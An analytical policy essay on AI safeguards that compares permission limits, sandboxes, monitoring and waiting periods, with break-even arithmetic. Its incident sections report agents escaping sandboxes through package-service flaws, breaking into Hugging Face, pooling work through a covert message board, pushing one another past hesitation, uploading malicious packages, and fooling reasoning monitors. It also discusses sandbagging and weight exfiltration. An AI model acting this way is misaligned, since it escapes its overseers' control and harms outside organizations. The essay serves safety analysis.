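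Detection is harder to make independent of capability. When an agent deletes a whole database, customers may complain within minutes, but if it slightly miscalculates one invoice in 50, nobody may notice for months. As models improve, they may make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones could be harder to spot. A misaligned agent could also corrupt data slowly, so that every clean backup expires before anyone notices. It could also choose irreversible actions more often than the 1% average. To guard against such an agent, a company should count every irreversible action that the agent's permissions allow, not the share that usually occurs.

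Real detection times can be much longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

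Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed that incident because it left out some tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review 9.2 million of them. That search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A thorough search was evidently possible, but a company that discovered damage to its data after seven months would need backups at least that old to restore it.

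### Reversible and irreversible threats at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic separately considers reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models that its staff use internally. It concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" in both cases, but for different reasons.

The argument about reversible threats is that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably need to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and the monitoring would probably catch at least one. Staff could then limit the damage. The company considers threats such as hidden flaws in its code and poisoned training data for later models. If staff found either in time, they could presumably remove the flaw or retrain the model, though retraining could be very expensive.

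The argument works even if the monitoring misses most attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of detection and the model makes 30, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But if a single success does irreversible damage and the first attempt succeeds, the monitoring has a 90% chance of missing it, and even if it raises an alert, the alert may come too late to prevent the damage.

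Anthropic's argument about irreversible threats concentrates on the risk that a model copies its own weights to outside computers or keeps running inside the company without permission or oversight. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain either one before it led to catastrophe. The company also distinguishes monitoring that reviews activity afterward from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and security for the weights. Blocking measures matter most for irreversible threats, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the company.

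The argument about reversible threats still depends on the models' capabilities. The 96% figure is based on the assumption that each attempt is equally likely to be seen. A model that could tell which activity Anthropic monitors might make all 30 attempts in unmonitored activity. Anthropic's case therefore relies partly on an argument from inability, its claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

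Mowshowitz doubts both arguments. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misaligned behavior, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out. Mowshowitz also questions whether the company can be trusted to notice one, since it learned about the tests with unintended internet access only through a later review, which it began after OpenAI's own incident. This challenge is fair, but attempts to break into systems are expected in a hacking test and would look more suspicious in ordinary office work.

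A model could deliberately do slightly worse work across many safety research projects. Anthropic treats this threat separately from the other reversible threats. Staff could redo the research if they knew about the problem, but there would be no single bad action for them to find. Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably discover deliberate underperformance over time, but is less confident that they would discover a model simply putting less effort into safety research.

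On irreversible threats, Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from escaping by copying themselves, and rejects the argument that the company could contain the harm afterward. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2. Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume its escape would be anything other than "quite bad".

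## When do permission limits and reversibility stop protecting?

Companies can lose control of which systems an agent reaches even while they are running it. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems, and Meta has reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### When the boundary has a flaw

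In the payments example, a flaw in the software that checks payments would defeat the cap, and more capable models are better at finding flaws.

For its hacking tests in July, OpenAI put its agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. Engineers left one opening, an internal service that fetched packages from the internet, so that the agents could install software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

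OpenAI also intended these agents to work separately, but the agents turned the package service into a message board, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. Many of them were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

An agent first got online through the package service on May 26, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around then. But the staff who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the internet access meant. They rebuilt the service, and by July 8 the agents were online again. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorized connection.

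Anthropic's incidents took much less skill, because a misconfiguration had left its models online. The misconfiguration resulted from a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, to enter real organizations' systems. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

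These two failures differ in how much they depended on the model's capability. OpenAI had a boundary, but its agents were skilled enough to get through it. Anthropic's boundary was missing, so even a much weaker model could have reached the internet. Better checking before each test would have fixed Anthropic's problem for every model, but it might not have fixed OpenAI's, since OpenAI had checked.

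OpenAI strengthened its containment after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that this had not prevented another breach. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

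In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

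Developers can reasonably reply that they can attack their own boundaries first. They have the source code and can make many attempts, and a flaw they fix stays fixed for later models. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have each model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before an evaluation begins. But such a test may miss flaws that models rarely find. If a model finds a way out in one run in 10,000, a company that makes 10,000 runs should expect about one escape, or ten if a better model finds a way out in one run in 1,000. If the agents share a message board, one discovery could let all of them escape.

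A more capable model is not always more likely to attempt a harmful action. In a simulated version of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the July test more than a hundredfold. These improvements make a flawed boundary less dangerous, but they depend on the model's behavior, so a company that relies on them no longer has a limit that works whatever the model does.

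### Guarded resources and absent ones

In OpenAI's July tests, the internet connection existed, and software controlled what could use it. A resource protected this way is only as safe as the software protecting it. That software is unnecessary when the resource is absent, like the database password that nobody issued to the coding agent.

Both companies have since moved toward leaving less within a model's reach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic tells testers to provide no internet connection by default and to keep the keys for using the model outside the test environment. OpenAI removed shared services that might have flaws and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds all the time instead of only when it needs them.

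But a credential missing from one environment may be available elsewhere. Once online, OpenAI's agents collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. OpenAI never issued those credentials, so withholding its own could not have prevented their use. Withholding credentials protects much better when the agent also has no network connection.

Some systems are also more fully disconnected than others. A computer with no network hardware has no connection to attack, while one that blocks every connection with software still relies on software that might fail. Many "offline" systems are closer to the second kind, because somebody has to send in new tasks and collect the results. The more a company removes, the less the agent can do. OpenAI provided the package service because some tasks require installing software.

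### Harm through permitted actions

Even a perfectly enforced permission limit doesn't prevent harm from the actions it allows. Suppose the payments agent also advises a manager on which cleaning contract to renew. If it recommends one that costs $400,000 a year when an equally good one costs $300,000, and the manager follows the advice, the company loses $100,000 a year. The agent's payment cap doesn't prevent this loss, because the manager signs the contract.

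A weak model's bad advice often contains obvious mistakes, whereas a very capable model could make bad advice look excellent. Monitors can be misled in the same way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions, so a model that was trying to mislead a monitor might be even more successful. The company's separate monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

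Agents can influence one another in the same way. During the July incident, an OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Some other agents refused to take part.

Companies can restrict how an agent gives advice. An agent that may only rate each contract from one to four, with no explanation, has little opportunity to persuade anyone. It can still give a wrong rating, though, and the manager loses a potentially useful explanation. Checking a random sample of ratings would probably expose an agent that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong only once, on the largest contract. It makes sense for somebody to evaluate the largest contracts without seeing the agent's advice.

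This reduces the harm but does not restore a fixed limit. If AI becomes much more persuasive than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, limits on an agent's tools will provide much less protection wherever people act on its advice.

### Safe actions that add up to harm

If a company runs 1,000 payments agents, each with its own $500 daily cap, the agents can lose $15 million in 30 days without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared cap of $50,000 a day would reduce the greatest possible loss over that period to $1.5 million. The company should keep the individual caps as well, or one faulty agent could use up the whole allowance each day. Even with both caps, 100 hostile agents could spend the full $50,000 each day and prevent the other 900 from paying legitimate bills.

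Money is easy to add up, but other permissions combine in less obvious ways. An agent that can read customer records and another that can email outsiders may each be safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can leak the records. A company with 20 kinds of permission can review each one, but there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

OpenAI's message board shows how this can happen. The agents divided up the work, with some looking for flaws and others for credentials, and pooled computing power from tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI concluded that this made them far more capable than any individual agent, although some agents got in each other's way.

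*AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* recommends designing safeguards to hold up across populations of agents rather than against one fixed opponent. This would mean setting shared caps on the agents' total activity and keeping agents with complementary permissions apart. The caps should hold up well as models improve, provided they count every agent. Separation is more fragile because agents that are good at finding hidden channels can undo it.

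### How routine use widens permissions

A company has more reason to loosen an agent's limits as the agent gets better. Suppose raising the payments agent's cap from $500 to $5,000 a day would save $1,000 a month in staff time but add $135,000 to the most the agent could lose in 30 days. If the main danger is that the agent loses that entire extra amount, the higher cap is worthwhile when the chance of this is below about 0.74% a month. A company would sensibly refuse the higher cap to an agent with a 2% monthly chance of such a loss and grant it to a better one with a 0.5% chance.

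The payment check works equally well for both agents, but the company has let the more capable one risk ten times as much. The company would probably base the 0.5% on the agent's record of ordinary work, which is poor evidence of how the agent would behave under attack or whether it has hidden aims.

Anthropic's experience partly fits this pattern. Anthropic says that by early April, its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring. The company then reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Companies can evidently take permissions back, but doing so may require a large effort.

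Some evidence also suggests that human review suffers as the workload grows. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the problems that automated monitors had flagged. The company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. These reviewers were judging training environments, not approving an agent's actions, so this is only indirect evidence that people tire of approval requests.

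### A systems-safety study of a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes could add up. It applies three safety engineering methods to a coding agent inside a typical frontier AI company. The methods are used to find harm that arises from interactions between people, software and procedures, even if no single part has failed.

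| Method | What the researchers examined | A main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether published policies describe a complete system of control | The policies name someone who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody who can cut it back |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How a control action could be unsafe, for example by coming too late | Slow warnings or slow decisions could make stopping an agent useless |
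| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How ordinary variation in daily work could combine into harm | Safeguards that work as designed can still erode through routine use |

The FRAM analysis describes a gradual drift in which staff grant exceptions to permission rules to get work done and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Meanwhile, the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce protection. They tend to happen together because they all result from pressure to be productive, too many alerts, and growing trust in the agent.

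Companies rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, describes combining alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same pressures raise every layer's miss rate to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through.

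Carlucci and colleagues found three other ways that protection could erode. A company may upgrade the model overnight but keep monitoring calibrated for the old one. As the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, its biases can become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its later work. Reviewers also usually see the agent's explanation along with its code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

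The researchers worked from public documents and did not observe any company's daily operations, so the erosion they describe is a plausible prediction rather than something they measured. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its controls. OpenAI's September incident does fit the finding about late intervention, because the warning came quickly but the model kept running for hours.

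Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the time from alert to intervention. Companies could also make exceptions expire. If staff grant three exceptions a week and remove one, 104 will remain after a year. If each expires after 30 days, about 13 will be in force at any time. Expiry works the same way for every model, though staff can undermine it by renewing exceptions without thinking.

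### Malicious users and downloadable weights

Limits on an agent's permissions protect the company that sets them, but they don't restrict a criminal who wants the agent to cause harm and can give it whatever permissions it needs. If the criminal has downloaded the model's weights, the developer also can't monitor how the model is used.

The developer's other safeguards may not last long. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data affects every copy of the weights, but users can put the missing knowledge back through prompts or further training, and the same material may be needed for work on vaccines or computer security. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon have hacking abilities comparable to those of its July models.

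Supporters of capability-independent safeguards can reply that society should also put defenses where the harm would occur. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening applies to every order, whether the customer had help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

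Better models can still weaken DNA screening. They might help a customer disguise an order or find a supplier that does not screen. Screening would hold up better if every supplier had to do it and they verified customers as well as sequences, because those checks depend less on recognizing a dangerous sequence. It would still not stop someone who can make the DNA without a supplier.

For hacking, the equivalent is to fix flaws before attackers can use them. If attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, a hospital that installs fixes within 20 days is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for up to 18 days. It could become safe again by using AI to install fixes within one day, but that may be impossible for old medical equipment that nobody updates anymore. Greater capability helps both sides, so the result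 depends on which side adopts it faster.

These defenses worked unevenly in the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, according to OpenAI (2026), though only after OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials and some private data. The public registry automatically removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

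### What each safeguard assumes

The strongest protections rely on simple facts about what an agent can reach or spend. The more a safeguard relies on someone recognizing harm, or on software having no flaws, the more a capable model can weaken it.

| Safeguard | Harm it covers | Assumption it rests on | Does greater capability erode the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential that nobody issues | Use of that credential from inside the agent's environment | The agent can't get a copy or find another route | Little while the environment is closed; more once the agent is online |
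| A sandbox | Access to outside systems | The boundary is in place and has no flaw that the agent can find | Yes, unless developers find and fix the flaws first |
| A payment cap | Loss through direct payments | The software checks every payment and counts every agent | Little, but companies may raise the cap for better agents |
| Separation between agents | Harm from combined permissions or pooled work | The agents have no hidden way to communicate | Yes |
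| Backups that the agent can't alter | Deleted or corrupted data | Someone notices the damage before the backups expire | Partly; subtler damage takes longer to notice |
| Human approval | Irreversible or high-stakes actions | The reviewer has time and can judge the action independently | Yes, through more work to review and more persuasive explanations |
| Monitoring | Harmful use of permitted actions | The monitor recognizes the harm and someone can stop it in time | Yes, unless monitoring improves as fast |
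| DNA synthesis screening | Weapons made with ordered DNA | Suppliers all screen and can recognize dangerous orders | Partly; disguised orders get easier, but a customer still needs a supplier |
| Fast software patching | Attacks on known flaws | Defenders install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws | It can go either way, because AI speeds up both sides |

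## Which safeguards should be permanent and which should wait for a threshold?

A company that knows which safeguards will still work as models improve has to decide which ones to run all the time. Evaluators miss some dangerous capabilities, so a safeguard triggered by a threshold will sometimes be off when the company needs it. A permanent safeguard avoids this problem, but the company has to spend resources on it even while the model is harmless.

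### A break-even rule

Suppose a safeguard costs *k* a month. Without it, a model that has the dangerous capability causes an expected loss of *H* a month, and the safeguard would prevent a share *e* of that loss. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the capability but evaluators have not found it.

A threshold policy turns the safeguard on once evaluators find the capability, so permanence only matters in months when they have found nothing. The arithmetic for acting on an unclear evaluation then applies to each of those months, and the safeguard is worth keeping on permanently if

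*e* × *q* × *H* > *k*.

With *k* = $2 million, *H* = $500 million and *e* = 0.8, the break-even value of *q* is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. The company should keep the safeguard on if there is more than a one-in-200 chance that evaluators have missed the capability.

The break-even point rises in proportion to the cost. The examples below are invented and keep the same *e* and *H* throughout.

| Safeguard | Cost per month | Break-even *q* |
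|---|---|---|
| Withholding network access that a model rarely needs | $100,000 | 0.025% |
| Misuse classifiers | $2 million | 0.5% |
| Monitoring everything a model does with tools | $20 million | 5% |
| Halting development | $300 million | 75% |

A company can estimate *q* from how often its evaluators make mistakes. Suppose 5% of new models have the dangerous capability, evaluators miss it in a fifth of those, and they raise a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have the capability, and evaluators clear 100 of them along with 8,550 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore 100 in 8,650, or about 1.2%, which is enough to justify the $2 million safeguard. If evaluators missed only 5% of dangerous models, *q* would fall to about 0.3% and the safeguard could wait for a threshold. Better evaluations can therefore replace some permanent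 safeguards, although *q* rises again after each test as users find new ways to get more from the model.

Some harms need no special capability. Any coding agent can delete a database by mistake, so *q* is effectively 100% for that harm, and an inexpensive protection against it should nearly always be permanent.

The value of *e* can also change. If the share of harm a classifier prevents falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because better models get around it, break-even rises from 0.5% to 2%. A capability-independent safeguard is a better candidate to make permanent because its *e* stays about the same as *H* grows.

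### What the calculation leaves out

Average losses are a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. A 1% chance each month of a $50 billion disaster has the same average as a steady loss of $500 million a month. But a company can learn from steady losses and change course, while nobody can undo a pandemic. A safeguard against irreversible harm can therefore reasonably stay on even when *q* is somewhat below break-even.

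The rule also assumes that a company can switch the safeguard on as soon as evaluators find the capability. If switching it on takes three months and the model stays in use, the company loses an extra 3 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $1.2 billion, which would be enough to run the safeguard for 50 years. The company could withdraw the model for those three months, but it would then lose the revenue. So it often makes sense to build and test a safeguard early, even if the company then leaves it off.

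The cost *k* should also include lost benefits. If a classifier wrongly blocks biologists and programmers from work worth $4 million a month, the full cost is $6 million and the break-even point rises to 1.5%.

Other people bear many of these costs, which can distort a company's decision in either direction. It may block too much because its customers lose most of that $4 million, or protect too little because the victims of an attack are mostly outsiders. A company worth $20 billion can't lose $50 billion, so its own average loss from the disaster above is only $200 million a month. Counting only its own costs and losses, the company's break-even is 1.25%, compared with 0.5% for society.

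### Four ways to combine the approaches

The rule helps decide about one safeguard at a time. A whole policy can combine permanent and threshold-triggered safeguards in at least four ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic between them now use some version of each.

| Combination | Problem it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent floor, with costly additions at thresholds | An underestimated model gets no protection | The additions still depend on evaluations |
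| Thresholds that set a model's permissions | Companies give better models wider access | A misjudged model gets too much access |
| Safeguards on by default, lifted only on evidence | Developers benefit from treating unclear results as safe | Somebody has to judge the evidence |
| Fixed waiting periods | People can't agree whether a model has crossed a threshold | The wait may be too short to find or fix anything |

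### OpenAI's floor for research models

OpenAI has put in place much of a permanent baseline of safeguards since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, the company required its new monitoring only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Within three months, a safeguard triggered by capability seems to have become nearly permanent. Frontier training also runs offline, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

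OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the stopping mechanism, a central system of the same name. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, explains how it works. When a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if Control Room has stopped the job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier authorizations. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut in 1975. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it.

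The refusal does not require the model's cooperation, so it should work about as well on a more capable model. But the 35 seconds start only when a monitor or a person decides to stop the job. In September, an alert came within 15 minutes, but OpenAI still needed hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Under a rule described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a job if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule still applies, a repeat of the September breach might last about 46 minutes when staff are unsure, and much less if the monitor stops the job itself. That would be a large improvement, but still enough time for an agent to copy many passwords.

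Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program that the agent has already started on someone else's computer could keep running. Control Room tracks all frontier research jobs in one place, but it doesn't track what those jobs have started outside the company.

OpenAI still adds more burdensome safeguards at thresholds, as it did for Astra. Control Room, part of its baseline safeguards, covers all frontier research, but OpenAI is still extending it to other research jobs, so for now someone has to decide which models count as frontier.

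### Thresholds that set a model's permissions

Threshold policies mostly add monitors, classifiers and security as models improve. A threshold can also limit what a model can access, which counters companies' tendency to widen an agent's permissions as it gets better.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the emergency step of no longer running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later allowed code execution again, with tighter restrictions, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

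A company could do the same thing routinely by fixing the expected loss it will accept. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a month from a payments agent. If it thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the agent would misuse its whole monthly allowance, it can cap the allowance at $200,000. For a more capable agent that it understands less well, it might assume 5% and set the cap at $20,000. If it wrongly assumes 0.5% for the second agent, the expected loss is $10,000 a month, ten times what it intended. But it still can't lose more than $200,000 a month, so a mistaken evaluation does less damage here than when it leaves a monitor switched off.

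This arrangement gives the least access to the most capable models, but customers pay for those models because they can do more, so companies will press to widen the permissions. An agent's record of good work is not enough to justify wider permissions. Evidence that it behaves well under attack, or that the company could quickly repair any damage, is more relevant.

### Safeguards that stay on until evidence lifts them

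This kind of default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. According to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item, OpenAI was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a "high" risk. In its September 2026 post on safety cases, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of the model's evaluation results.

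OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a safeguard being loosened on evidence. During limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, staff saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because individual steps had looked acceptable even when they added up to something nobody would have approved.

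OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access. OpenAI had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first, and has since tuned it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

A default-on safeguard ought to work this way, but the evidence was fairly narrow, because replaying known failures provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI published the post on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

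The evidence gets harder to judge when a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm, because the developer then has to show that its other protections are good enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A default is also much weaker if the company that wants to lift it decides when the evidence is sufficient. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work would strengthen a default most if OpenAI had to wait for their findings before relaxing any safeguard.

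### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers adopt such a burden of proof together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, sets out two principles. Developers should accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

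The argument for having all developers use the same thresholds is that a cautious developer would not fall behind less cautious ones. OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common yardstick and call it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed this measure of text prediction a week earlier. It has the same weaknesses as a shared limit that it has in forecasting. Models with the same score can have very different abilities, and different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

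They also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a different and probably more useful kind of threshold. Evaluators would check whether a particular safeguard still works on a model instead of estimating when the model becomes dangerous. Perplexity doesn't measure this, and no score for predicting text would have shown how much harder Astra is to monitor than Sol. It might be reasonable to use perplexity to choose which models to examine closely, and tests of the monitoring itself to decide whether development continues.

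Constantin points out that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no consequence for breaking the rules. The education technology researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair to the current proposal, since an undefined, unchecked limit that developers can loosen later doesn't bind anyone. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could still become a real limit if somebody other than the developer had to accept the demonstration.

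### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's new waiting period requires much less agreement about what a model can do. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Someone still has to decide whether the model advances the frontier, but that is easier than deciding whether AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.97 or 2.

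The delay this causes depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the previous model does. During a wait of *W* days, they do work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Setback from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
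|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A fixed wait sets research back only a little when a new model is slightly better, and more when the model would speed up research dramatically, which is when caution is most valuable. Nobody has to measure the speed-up for this to happen. The setback can never be longer than the wait, though.

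The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, the waits would delay that by at most 84 days. He deliberately assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If research instead continues at the previous generation's speed, and each generation doubles the pace, the six waits add only 42 days, which strengthens his objection.

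Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a longer wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that the company's 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 he recommends for everyone. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever competitors do.

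How useful a wait is also depends on the work people do during it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time, whereas current models offer plenty to study. Fourteen days, about as long as METR had to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, is enough for a limited outside review but not for a months-long laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

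Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model combines a minimum wait with a condition. The company says it will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times, it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests the company had useful work to do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

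In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be, but both could use the same mechanism with a different number of days.

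The 14 days can test whether the rule is workable. Researchers will have to separate work that makes models more capable from safety research and product development, although the same improvement to a training method may serve all three. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic are well placed to check how staff classify their work.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's longer wait is part of an outline for federal legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Most of these would apply to frontier developers even if no one had found a model to be dangerous.

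The speed limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, and those build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. Developers have used AI for years to speed up calculations and filter data, so a legislator would struggle to list which uses to prohibit. A waiting period makes that list unnecessary because, for 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models at all. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, but it would need something like a capability evaluation to decide when to do so. The longest and most burdensome waits would therefore still depend on thresholds.

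Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legal outline but doubts its underlying belief that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Amodei hopes that good practice at Anthropic will lead other companies to improve theirs. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate, and adds that Anthropic's success also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence.

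### One policy for a coding agent

The software company with the overnight coding agent could combine all four approaches. Suppose it uses the developer's published evaluations and its own trials to sort models into three levels of hacking ability. A model at the low level clearly fails tests of breaking into ordinary networks. At the uncertain level, evaluators can't rule out that the model could break into well-defended networks. At the high level, they have seen it do so.

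| Safeguard | Low | Uncertain | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login for the customer database | None | None | None |
| Backups | Out of the agent's reach; staff test them weekly | Same | Same |
| Irreversible changes | A person approves each one | Same | Same |
| A new model's first 14 days | Practice projects only | Same | Same |
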